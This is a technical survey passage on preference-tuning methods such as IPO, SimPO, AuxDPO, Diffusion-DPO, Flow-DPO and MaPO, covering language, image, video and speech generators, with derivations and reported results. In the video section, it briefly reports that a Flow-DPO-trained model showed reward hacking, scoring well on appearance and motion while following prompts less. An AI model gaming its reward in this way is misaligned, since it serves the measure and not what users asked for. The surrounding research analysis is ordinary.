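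Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. They showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so a large enough β always keeps the policy near the reference. The loss for training on labelled pairs is

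$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The target of $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the gap is $1/\beta$ with the preferred sample first and 0 in reverse order, so the best single target is their midpoint. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss in terms of implicit rewards, which makes the target for their gap ½ for any β.

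In the earlier example with log-ratios of +2 and −3, the gap is 5. At β = 0.1, this is IPO's target, so the IPO loss is zero and training on that pair stops. The DPO loss is still 0.474 and would keep widening the gap. If the gap grew beyond 5, the IPO loss would reduce it back towards 5.

The next table compares the optimal policies for two outputs, A and B, when the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5 and β is 5, a strong penalty.

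| Share of labellers who choose A | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.569 | 0.515 |
| 99% | 0.715 | 0.524 |
| 99.9% | 0.799 | 0.525 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.525 |

Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small policies over three outputs, using one comparison for each pair. One output won both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that output at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work. The table shows two drawbacks of IPO. It barely distinguishes a preference of 99% from one of 100%, and at the same β it moves the policy less than DPO does even when labellers disagree.

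### Preferences that no reward can explain

The Bradley-Terry model also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which means labellers should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of rewards fits all three results.

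Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this inconsistency by adding the log-odds around a triangle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the example. The total is zero for every triangle if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. They call the average squared total the triangle-curl. If it is above zero, and all preference probabilities and predictions stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, DPO fits the data with an error that a larger network cannot remove.

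The worst case is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. A reward model can then do no better than score all three equally, which gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.582 for predicting the true probabilities. Wills and colleagues left it to future work to develop a method for estimating the triangle-curl from data, so its size in real preference datasets is unclear.

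This failure gives no reason to prefer RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Azar and colleagues proved that if the reward-model loss has a finite minimum, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, even when the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model that both methods fit.

### Using ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for two outputs that seem equally good, although such ties are common. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated both outputs roughly equally in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Developers often discard such ties.

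Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced Bradley-Terry with two older models that include ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. The first output wins with probability $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, where $d$ is the gap in implicit reward and $\alpha$ is the threshold. They set $\alpha$ to log 3, so two equal outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a gap of 3, the better output wins 87% of the time and ties 11% of the time. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

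Training on a tie pulls the gap in implicit reward towards zero, which pulls the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities towards its value under the reference policy. Tied pairs can therefore restore some of the restraint that is lost when labels are unanimous. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation labelled as preferred, kept the policy closer to the reference but made its outputs worse. The two new losses also kept it closer, without the drop in quality.

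### The loss restrains the policy only on the sampled pairs

RLHF samples from the current policy, so its KL penalty applies to any unusual outputs the policy starts producing, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the outputs in the dataset.

An example from Azar and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. The reference policy gives three outputs equal probability, but the data compare only the first two. If the best ratio between these two is 2 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 achieves it, and so does one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. Both have the same loss, although the second almost always produces an output that nobody has judged. IPO has the same weakness because its target also concerns only the ratio. In both methods, a pair's loss can fall while both of its outputs become less likely.

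Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a formal comparison with RLHF. They assumed that the pairs come from the reference policy and that both methods learn rewards that are accurate on average over its outputs. For DPO to have a performance guarantee, they proved, the reference policy must cover every policy that training could produce:

$$\max_{x, y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

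Under their assumptions, this condition, called global coverage, is also sufficient. DPO's shortfall from the optimal policy is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward. But if a language model's policy could be any distribution over the $10^{94}$ possible 20-token texts counted earlier, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{94}$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the network's structure rules out most of those distributions.

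RLHF requires less coverage from the reference policy than DPO does. The reference incurs no KL penalty, so the optimal policy must gain at least as much extra reward as it loses to its own penalty. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the extra reward is at most 2R, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. The reference therefore needs to cover only policies within that limit. Song and colleagues caution that even this weaker condition can involve a large constant, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some rare outputs far more likely than the reference does.

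Their proof that DPO can fail shows that a bad policy can fit the data well, but not that training would lead to it. They therefore also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled outputs from the policy. On the Reddit summarisation data, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42% to 46% and the KL divergence fell from 45 to 27. HyPO needs no reward model or value model, but unlike DPO it has to generate text during training, and its win rates were still below those reported for PPO in a similar setup.

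### A policy that cannot express the reward

The original derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so changing the probability of one output also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does when no setting of the parameters produces the true reward. An estimator is misspecified when the set of models it selects from doesn't include the true one.

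Their example has three outputs, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives all three equal probability. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy cannot make both A and B more likely than C.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The implicit reward gap between A and C is βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β. This fits the data but makes B, the best output, less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model moves θ in the opposite direction, because it maximises the average reward of the policy's outputs. At β = 1 the results are:

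| Output | Reward | Reference policy | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

When a policy cannot express the true reward, DPO can make it worse than the reference, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. In one such case, DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction if most comparisons had been between a different pair of responses.

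DPO fails in this example even though the reference policy covers all three outputs well, with $C$ = 3. This is consistent with the guarantee that Song and colleagues proved, because they also assumed an accurate implicit reward, which the one-parameter policy is too inflexible to provide.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each output in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty limits them to adjustments that would not change RLHF's solution. In the example, the penalty allows AuxDPO to add the same amount to A and B. With 1.5 added to each, setting βθ to −0.5 reproduces all the true reward gaps, and the policy now favours B. They proved that the method approaches the RLHF solution when β is large, a setting that keeps the policy near the reference.

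They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the models trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0% respectively. The gains fit the theory, but they do not prove that misspecification was the cause, because the extra numbers also weaken the pressure to fit each label, which could reduce overfitting.

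### Updating the reference policy

A developer can update the reference policy during training, either by copying the current policy into it at intervals or by moving it a little towards the current policy at every step. A full copy resets all the implicit rewards to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing have a weight of 0.5 again, and the policy can continue to improve.

Replacing the reference policy with the latest policy after each round weakens the limit on the total change. If each round reaches its optimum with the same preferences, every round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ rounds at β have the same result as one round at β/k. In the example used to derive the loss, output C has a probability of 0.53 after one round at β = 1 and 0.80 after two, the same as after one round at β = 0.5. Clipping in PPO has the same limitation.

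### Dropping the reference policy

Other methods, including contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), remove the reference policy. Nath and colleagues interpret all three as assuming a uniform reference policy, which gives every output the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss then cancel, leaving only the policy's probabilities.

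CPO and ORPO leave the reference model out of the loss, which saves the compute needed to run it. Both add an SFT term on the preferred samples, which discourages the policy from making them less likely. ORPO scores outputs by their odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and combines SFT and preference training in a single stage.

Without a reference policy, output length becomes a problem. A ten-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token has a total of −15. A twenty-token answer averaging −1.2 has a total of −24, so it looks much worse even though its tokens are more likely. In DPO, the reference policy's log-probabilities offset most of this difference. SimPO instead divides by the number of tokens, $|y|$, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ξ-DPO*:

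$$s_\theta(x, y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The margin γ is the lead the preferred sample should have. If the longer answer is preferred and β is 2, its lead is 0.6. With γ = 1, this is 0.4 short and the loss is 0.913. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows beyond γ, so training does not stop there as it does at IPO's target.

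In SimPO, β only scales the scores and is unrelated to a KL penalty. The loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of training can limit that movement. Nath and colleagues note that unanimous preferences again require an infinite gap. DPO has the same weakness, but its solution, unlike SimPO's, remains tied to the reference policy when labellers disagree.

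SimPO can also be hard to tune. Fan and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B on pairs whose two outputs were close in quality, with β at 2. GPT-4 gave the model a win rate of 49% with the margin γ at 1, 47% with γ at 3 and only 3% with γ at 6. On pairs with a large difference in quality, and β at 10, the win rate stayed between 30% and 31% for the same three margins. DPO, which keeps the reference policy, also needs tuning. In earlier DPO results that they reproduce, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate from 43% to 33% on the close pairs but increased it from 7% to 31% on the pairs with a large difference.

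ξ-DPO also has no reference policy. It divides the difference between the two length-averaged log-probabilities by the size of their sum, which keeps the result between −1 and 1 and cancels β. It then uses a squared loss with a finite target, as IPO does, but penalises pairs only weakly for exceeding the target. The target comes from the spread of gaps in the data before training, so developers choose one setting instead of two.

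## Extending the loss to diffusion, flow and masked models, from late 2023

A language model that generates one token at a time gives the exact log-probabilities that DPO's loss requires, but most image and video generators and many speech models do not. From late 2023, researchers replaced the log-probabilities with quantities that these models already compute during training, such as the error in predicting added noise. The new losses have the same form as DPO's but rely on further approximations.

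### How these models generate, and why exact probabilities are expensive

A diffusion model turns random noise into an output in many small steps. Training mixes a real image or recording $y_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ at a level $t$ between 1 and $T$, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture $y_t$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate, the model starts from pure noise at level $T$ and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts. Each step has a simple probability, but the exact probability of the final output is an integral over every sequence of intermediate steps that could lead to it, which nobody can compute.

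Flow-matching models follow a smooth path between noise and data. The common version mixes a clean sample $y_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns the velocity $v = \epsilon - y_0$, the direction and speed at which the mixture moves towards noise. Generation follows the predicted velocity backwards, so each starting noise leads to one output. The output's probability depends on how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the path. Computing this takes many evaluations of the network and its derivatives for every sample, which is too slow to repeat at each training step.

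Masked generative models, also called masked or discrete diffusion models, start from a sequence in which every token is hidden. The network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps some of its predictions and predicts the rest again. It learns to do this by filling in training sequences that have a random share of their tokens hidden. One pass gives the probability of the hidden tokens given the visible ones, but the probability of the whole sequence depends on all the orders in which its tokens could have been filled in.

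### From whole denoising paths to one noise level

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO to diffusion models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, assigns a reward $R$ to the whole denoising path $y_{0:T}$, from pure noise to finished image. The reward of an image is the average of $R$ over the paths that end in it. The KL penalty also applies to whole paths, and is at least as large as the KL divergence between the distributions of final images.

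A path is a single object with a probability, so the derivation of DPO carries over:

$$R(x, y_{0:T}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T} \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function again cancels within a pair, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^w, y^l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_{0:T} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_{0:T} \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

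The inner average is over the paths by which the policy could have reached each image. Sampling those paths given only the finished image is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO instead generates paths by adding noise to the image, as in ordinary diffusion training. This first approximation is accurate if the policy's denoising steps closely reverse the noising process.

The log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its $T$ steps, or $T$ times their average. Computing every step for every pair would be very slow. Because $-\log \sigma$ is convex, its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values, by Jensen's inequality. Moving the average over noise levels outside $-\log \sigma$ therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and one random noise level per pair is enough to estimate the bound.

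The bound can be loose. For example, if a path has two steps and the scaled gap between the two images is 3 at one noise level and −1 at the other, the average gap is 1 and the original loss is 0.313. The bound instead averages the losses at each level, 0.049 and 1.313, which gives 0.681. The original loss depends only on the average gap across the path, while the bound also penalises each noise level at which the policy does not favour the preferred image.

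Finally, each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution, so its log-probability reduces to a squared error. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise minus the reference policy's error on the same noisy image:

$$\Delta(y, t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t, t, x)\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^w, y^l),\, t,\, \epsilon}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \big(\Delta(y^w, t) - \Delta(y^l, t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

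The weight $\omega_t$ depends on the noise level, but developers usually drop it and fold $T$ into β. The errors of the two models also differ only slightly, so β is typically in the thousands. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used 3,000 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

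Suppose the reference policy's error is 0.1002 on both noisy images. If the policy's error is 0.1000 on the preferred image and 0.1003 on the dispreferred one, the values of $\Delta$ are −0.0002 and 0.0001. With a combined constant of 5,000, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201, down from 0.693 at the start. As in DPO, the loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so it can fall even if the policy gets worse at denoising both images.

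### Velocity errors and hidden tokens

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, derived the flow-matching version, Flow-DPO, by substitution. In a straight-line mixture, an error in the velocity corresponds to an error in the noise that is $(1-t)$ times as large. Replacing the noise errors with velocity errors gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flow-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\big(\Delta_v(y^w, t) - \Delta_v(y^l, t)\big)\right)\right], \qquad \beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

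where $\Delta_v$ is the policy's squared velocity error minus the reference policy's. The loss inherits the approximations of Diffusion-DPO, including the use of one noise level in place of the whole path. The velocity error stands in for a negative log-probability that a flow model could calculate but only at great cost.

The exact substitution makes β depend on the noise level. β keeps 81% of its full value at $t$ = 0.1 but only 1% at $t$ = 0.9, so the penalty almost disappears when the sample is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues got better results with a constant β, although this departs from the derivation.

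The simplest loss for masked models hides a random share of the tokens in each output and replaces DPO's log-probability of the whole output with the log-probability of the hidden tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used it alongside the autoregressive and flow-matching losses in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*. The loss is a one-sample approximation, so its value depends on which tokens are hidden.

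Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, instead used a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole output, averaged over masking levels:

$$B_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ hidden}} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_t, x)\right] \le \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $t$ is the expected share of hidden tokens, and dividing by it scales the sum up to the full sequence. The loss is DPO's with $B$ in place of every log-probability. For a well-trained model the bound is close to the true value, but estimates of it are noisy. For example, a sum of −30 with 20% of the tokens hidden gives an estimate of −150, while a sum of −160 with 80% hidden gives −200.

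This noise also biases the loss upward because the loss is convex, as in Jensen's inequality. If the true gap is 1 but the estimates are equally likely to be 3 or −1, the average loss is again 0.681 instead of 0.313. Zhu and colleagues proved that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated gap, so reducing the noise also reduces the bias.

Drawing eight samples per output, each at its own masking level, reduces the error in the likelihood estimates. Hiding the same tokens for the policy and the reference policy reduces the error in their log-ratio without extra computation. The two models start out identical and remain similar, so a mask that makes the estimate too high for one usually does so for the other, and most of the error cancels. After training this way on 350,000 preference pairs, the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaDA scored 4.7 points higher on the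 mathematics test GSM8K, 3.0 higher on the programming test HumanEval and 4.3 higher on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers.

### Results on images

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of about 850,000 image pairs. Users of a web application had compared the two images in each pair, which were generated from their own prompts. Wallace and colleagues reported that human raters preferred the fine-tuned SDXL to the original.

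Later comparisons by other groups are more mixed. Jiang and colleagues scored images from the published models with several networks that predict human preference. On 424 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the DPO-trained SDXL beat the original on 71.7% of prompts according to PickScore and 65.8% according to ImageReward. Averaged over six scores and two prompt sets, the win rate was 65.2% for the DPO-trained SDXL and 63.8% for the DPO-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore's developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic votes, so it is likely to give higher scores to models trained on the same votes.

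On Imgsys, a public site where anonymous visitors vote between images, the DPO-trained SDXL did no better than the original. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, report that SDXL ranked 18th of 25 models on 3 June 2024 and its Diffusion-DPO version ranked 20th. The two-place gap may mean little, but the ranking shows no large improvement that holds across prompts and judges.

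Hong and colleagues also compared methods for training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2. Their own method, margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO), has no reference policy.

| Model | Aesthetic score | HPS v2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| SFT on preferred images | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.7 |
| MaPO | 6.17 | 31.2 | 22.5 |

SFT on the preferred images lowered all three scores. Many images in the dataset came from models weaker than SDXL, so even the preferred ones could be worse than what SDXL already produced. A model can still learn from such pairs with a preference loss, because the loss uses the difference between the two images.

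### When the preferred images look unlike the reference policy's

MaPO addresses what Hong and colleagues call reference mismatch, a large difference between the images in the preference data and those the reference policy tends to produce. Image preferences often concern style, so the problem arises easily. If the preferred images are pixel art and the reference policy tends to produce photographs, it gives the preferred images a much lower probability than the dispreferred ones. As in the earlier example with log-probabilities of −60 and −55, the loss can then be low while the trained policy still gives pixel art the lower probability.

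Mismatch can also come from the dispreferred images. Hong and colleagues argue that if the reference policy already assigns them very low probability, the policy satisfies the preference before training and has little left to learn. This second argument is weaker, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and the loss therefore still pushes such pairs further apart.

MaPO drops the reference policy and adds a supervised term on the preferred images:

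$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y^w_t, t, x)\|^2 - \beta \log \sigma\Big(T\big(\phi_\theta(y^w) - \phi_\theta(y^l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi_\theta(y) = \frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}$$

Here $e$ is the policy's average weighted denoising error on the image. The score $\phi$ is close to 1 when $e$ is small and flattens out towards 0 as $e$ grows, so training does less to raise the error on a dispreferred image once that error is already large.

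To test MaPO, Hong and colleagues built small datasets of 1,000 pairs with SDXL. For one, they generated the preferred images with a prompt prefix for a cartoon or pixel-art style and the dispreferred ones with a prefix for realistic images. For another, they added a request for sexual content to the prompts of the dispreferred images only. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose MaPO over both SFT and Diffusion-DPO for nearly every pixel-art prompt and at least 73% of cartoon prompts. On safety, it chose MaPO over SFT 92% of the time and over Diffusion-DPO 87%. Lowering Diffusion-DPO's β from 2,500 to as little as 50 still produced only faint cartoon features.

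These results show that Diffusion-DPO can fail to teach a new style from a small dataset, but they do not establish that the reference policy is the cause. MaPO also adds a supervised term, and SFT alone did better than Diffusion-DPO on the cartoon data. Fitting the reference policy to the preferred samples first, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, might therefore give Diffusion-DPO part of MaPO's gain. MaPO's efficiency is a clearer advantage. On four A100 GPUs, it cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%, and allowed a batch four times as large.

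### Choosing the strength after training

Jiang and colleagues kept the reference policy but changed its role. They first used a toy dataset of points in eight clusters, four preferred and four dispreferred, to show how Diffusion-DPO can overfit. The trained model did not match the ideal distribution, and long training made it collapse onto part of the preferred data.

Their alternative, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), trains with DPO only briefly and then strengthens the effect during generation. At every denoising step, it combines the noise predictions of the reference policy and the DPO-trained model:

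$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting $w$ = 1 gives the DPO-trained model, and a larger $w$ moves further in the same direction. If DPO training has multiplied each image's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, guidance with weight $w$ is meant to multiply it by $\exp(wr/\beta)$ instead. This has roughly the same effect as dividing β by $w$, but a user can choose the strength for each image without retraining. The match is inexact because combining predictions at each noise level does not generally produce the reweighted distribution.

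A second version, contrastive PGD (cPGD), replaces the DPO loss with ordinary diffusion training. It trains one copy of the model on the preferred images and another on the dispreferred ones, and adds the difference between their predictions to the reference policy's prediction.

| Method | Average win rate over SDXL | Average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
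| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Using the DPO-trained SDXL as the base for PGD raised the win rate over the original to 74.8%. These figures come from the same predicted scores as before, not from human raters. A guidance weight above about 6 made the images worse. Running an extra network at each step doubled the generation time, although Jiang and colleagues also distilled cPGD into a single model. The results suggest that some of Diffusion-DPO's weakness comes from changing the network's parameters too much, since a lightly trained model with guidance can do better.

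### Video

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-DPO's constant β on video models. They hired annotators to compare videos from 12 generators, producing 182,000 pairs labelled separately for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. They trained a reward model, VideoReward, on these labels and used it to relabel the pairs for DPO. The next table gives the share of prompts in VideoGen-Eval, a public set, on which VideoReward scored each trained model above the original.

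| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred videos | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-DPO, β varies with noise | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

With the derived, varying β, the videos scored well for appearance and motion but followed the prompt much less often than the original model's. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and also saw visual artefacts. The total score on VBench, a separate benchmark, fell from 83.2 to 80.9 with the varying β and rose to 83.4 with the constant one. The researchers suggest that the varying β trains the noise levels unevenly, which is harmful when one network handles all of them.

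The win rates are high partly because the judge, VideoReward, also labelled the training pairs. Human annotators also preferred the constant-β model to the original. However, long training with Flow-DPO badly damaged video quality, and the group limited the damage by training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

The earlier *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoided human labels by generating four videos for each of 10,000 prompts, ranking each set with a combined automatic score and pairing the best with the worst. Training gave more weight to pairs with unusual scores, which tended to differ more clearly. VideoCrafter2's VBench total rose from 80.4 to 81.9, while SFT lowered it to 78.8. However, the ranking score drew on VBench's own criteria and PickScore did not change, so the gain may be narrower than the VBench total suggests. According to the survey *Video Generation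 Models* (2026), preference training of video diffusion models is still often unstable and expensive.

### Speech as a sequence of diffused frames

Diffusion-DPO reached audio in 2024 with Tango 2, which generates sounds from text descriptions. Speech synthesis posed a further problem, because some speech models combine diffusion with the step-by-step generation of a language model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to one of these, DiTAR, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models*. DiTAR represents speech as a sequence of continuous vectors, and a small diffusion model generates each vector from noise, given all the vectors before it. This keeps detail that would be lost by rounding sound to the nearest entry in a codebook of discrete tokens, but it also removes the exact token probabilities that DPO uses.

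Their method, ARDM-DPO, treats the denoising of all the frames as one long path and gives the reward to the finished clip. The path's log-ratio is a sum over frames and noise levels. The same steps as in Diffusion-DPO lead to the flow-style loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\bar{\Delta}_v(y^w, t) - \bar{\Delta}_v(y^l, t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_v$ is the policy's velocity error minus the reference policy's, averaged over the frames of a clip. The average runs separately over each clip because the two can differ in length. A strict sum over the path would give longer clips more influence, so the average also works as a length correction, much like the one in SimPO.

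The group fine-tuned a 0.4-billion-parameter DiTAR model pretrained on about 280,000 hours of Chinese and English audio. The model generated all the pairs used for fine-tuning.

The first task was to make speech less monotonous. The group measured expressiveness by the variance of the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The model generated 32 spoken versions of each text, and the group paired the version with the highest variance with the one with the lowest, producing 256,000 pairs in total. The comparison method, RAFT, repeatedly fine-tuned the model on only the highest-variance version.

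| Method | Pitch variance | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2 | 0.770 | 5.17% |
| Best of 64 samples | 26.6 | 0.770 | 4.93% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 20.1 | 0.756 | 5.99% |
| ARDM-DPO, 200 steps, β = 200 | 29.2 | 0.765 | 3.73% |

ARDM-DPO doubled the variance and beat choosing the best of 64 samples, which takes 64 times as much generation. It also changed the model much less than RAFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.010 compared with 0.237. Twenty listeners compared clips from the original and trained models, and found the trained model more expressive in 84.7% of comparisons. On naturalness, the trained model lost 13.5% of comparisons and won 5%. On speaker similarity, it lost 16.9% and won 13.6%. The rest were ties.

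The second task used long Chinese sentences with repeated phrases, in which speech models often skip or insert words. A speech recogniser scored 16 versions of each sentence by how probable the intended text was given the audio, and the best and worst formed 430,000 pairs. After 9,000 steps at β = 1,600, the CER on a difficult test set fell from 8.37% to 6.32%. Speaker similarity did not drop, and listeners judged the two models equally natural in 88.7% of comparisons.

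Stability differed sharply between the tasks. In the pitch task, speaker similarity declined throughout training at every β the group tried, so they had to stop early. Picking the best of 64 samples raised pitch variance without reducing similarity, so more varied pitch did not explain the decline. In the second task, β values of 400 or less increased the errors within 300 steps, while a β of 6,400 made training very slow. The tasks possibly differed because intelligibility has a natural upper limit and pitch variance does not, but the experiments did not test this.

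The group also tracked the denoising errors in the pitch task. DPO should lower the error on preferred clips and raise it on dispreferred ones. Both errors rose, so by this measure the preferred clips became less probable too. Language models trained with DPO show the same effect.

### Generators with only a few steps

Newer generators produce an image in one to four steps, often by distilling a diffusion model. Many of them map noise straight to an image, without a path of small Gaussian steps, so the losses above no longer apply directly. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, used the speed of these models to estimate the missing probabilities from samples. For each prompt, the policy and the reference policy each generate $N$ images, and a pretrained encoder $\phi$ turns every image into a vector. The estimated probability of an image $y$ is high if many of the samples lie close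 to it:

$$\hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} k_h\big(\phi(y), \phi(y^{(n)})\big), \qquad y^{(n)} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The kernel $k_h$ is a Gaussian that falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. FestDPO uses these estimates in the ordinary DPO loss. Training then moves the policy's samples towards the preferred image and away from the dispreferred one.

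Lee and colleagues proved that the loss approaches DPO's as $N$ grows and $h$ shrinks, provided that $Nh^d$ also grows without limit, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In a space of 100 dimensions with $h$ = 0.5, even $Nh^d = 1$ would require about $10^{30}$ samples, and the image experiments used 12. The proof therefore provides little support for the method in these experiments, and its success there has to be judged from the results.

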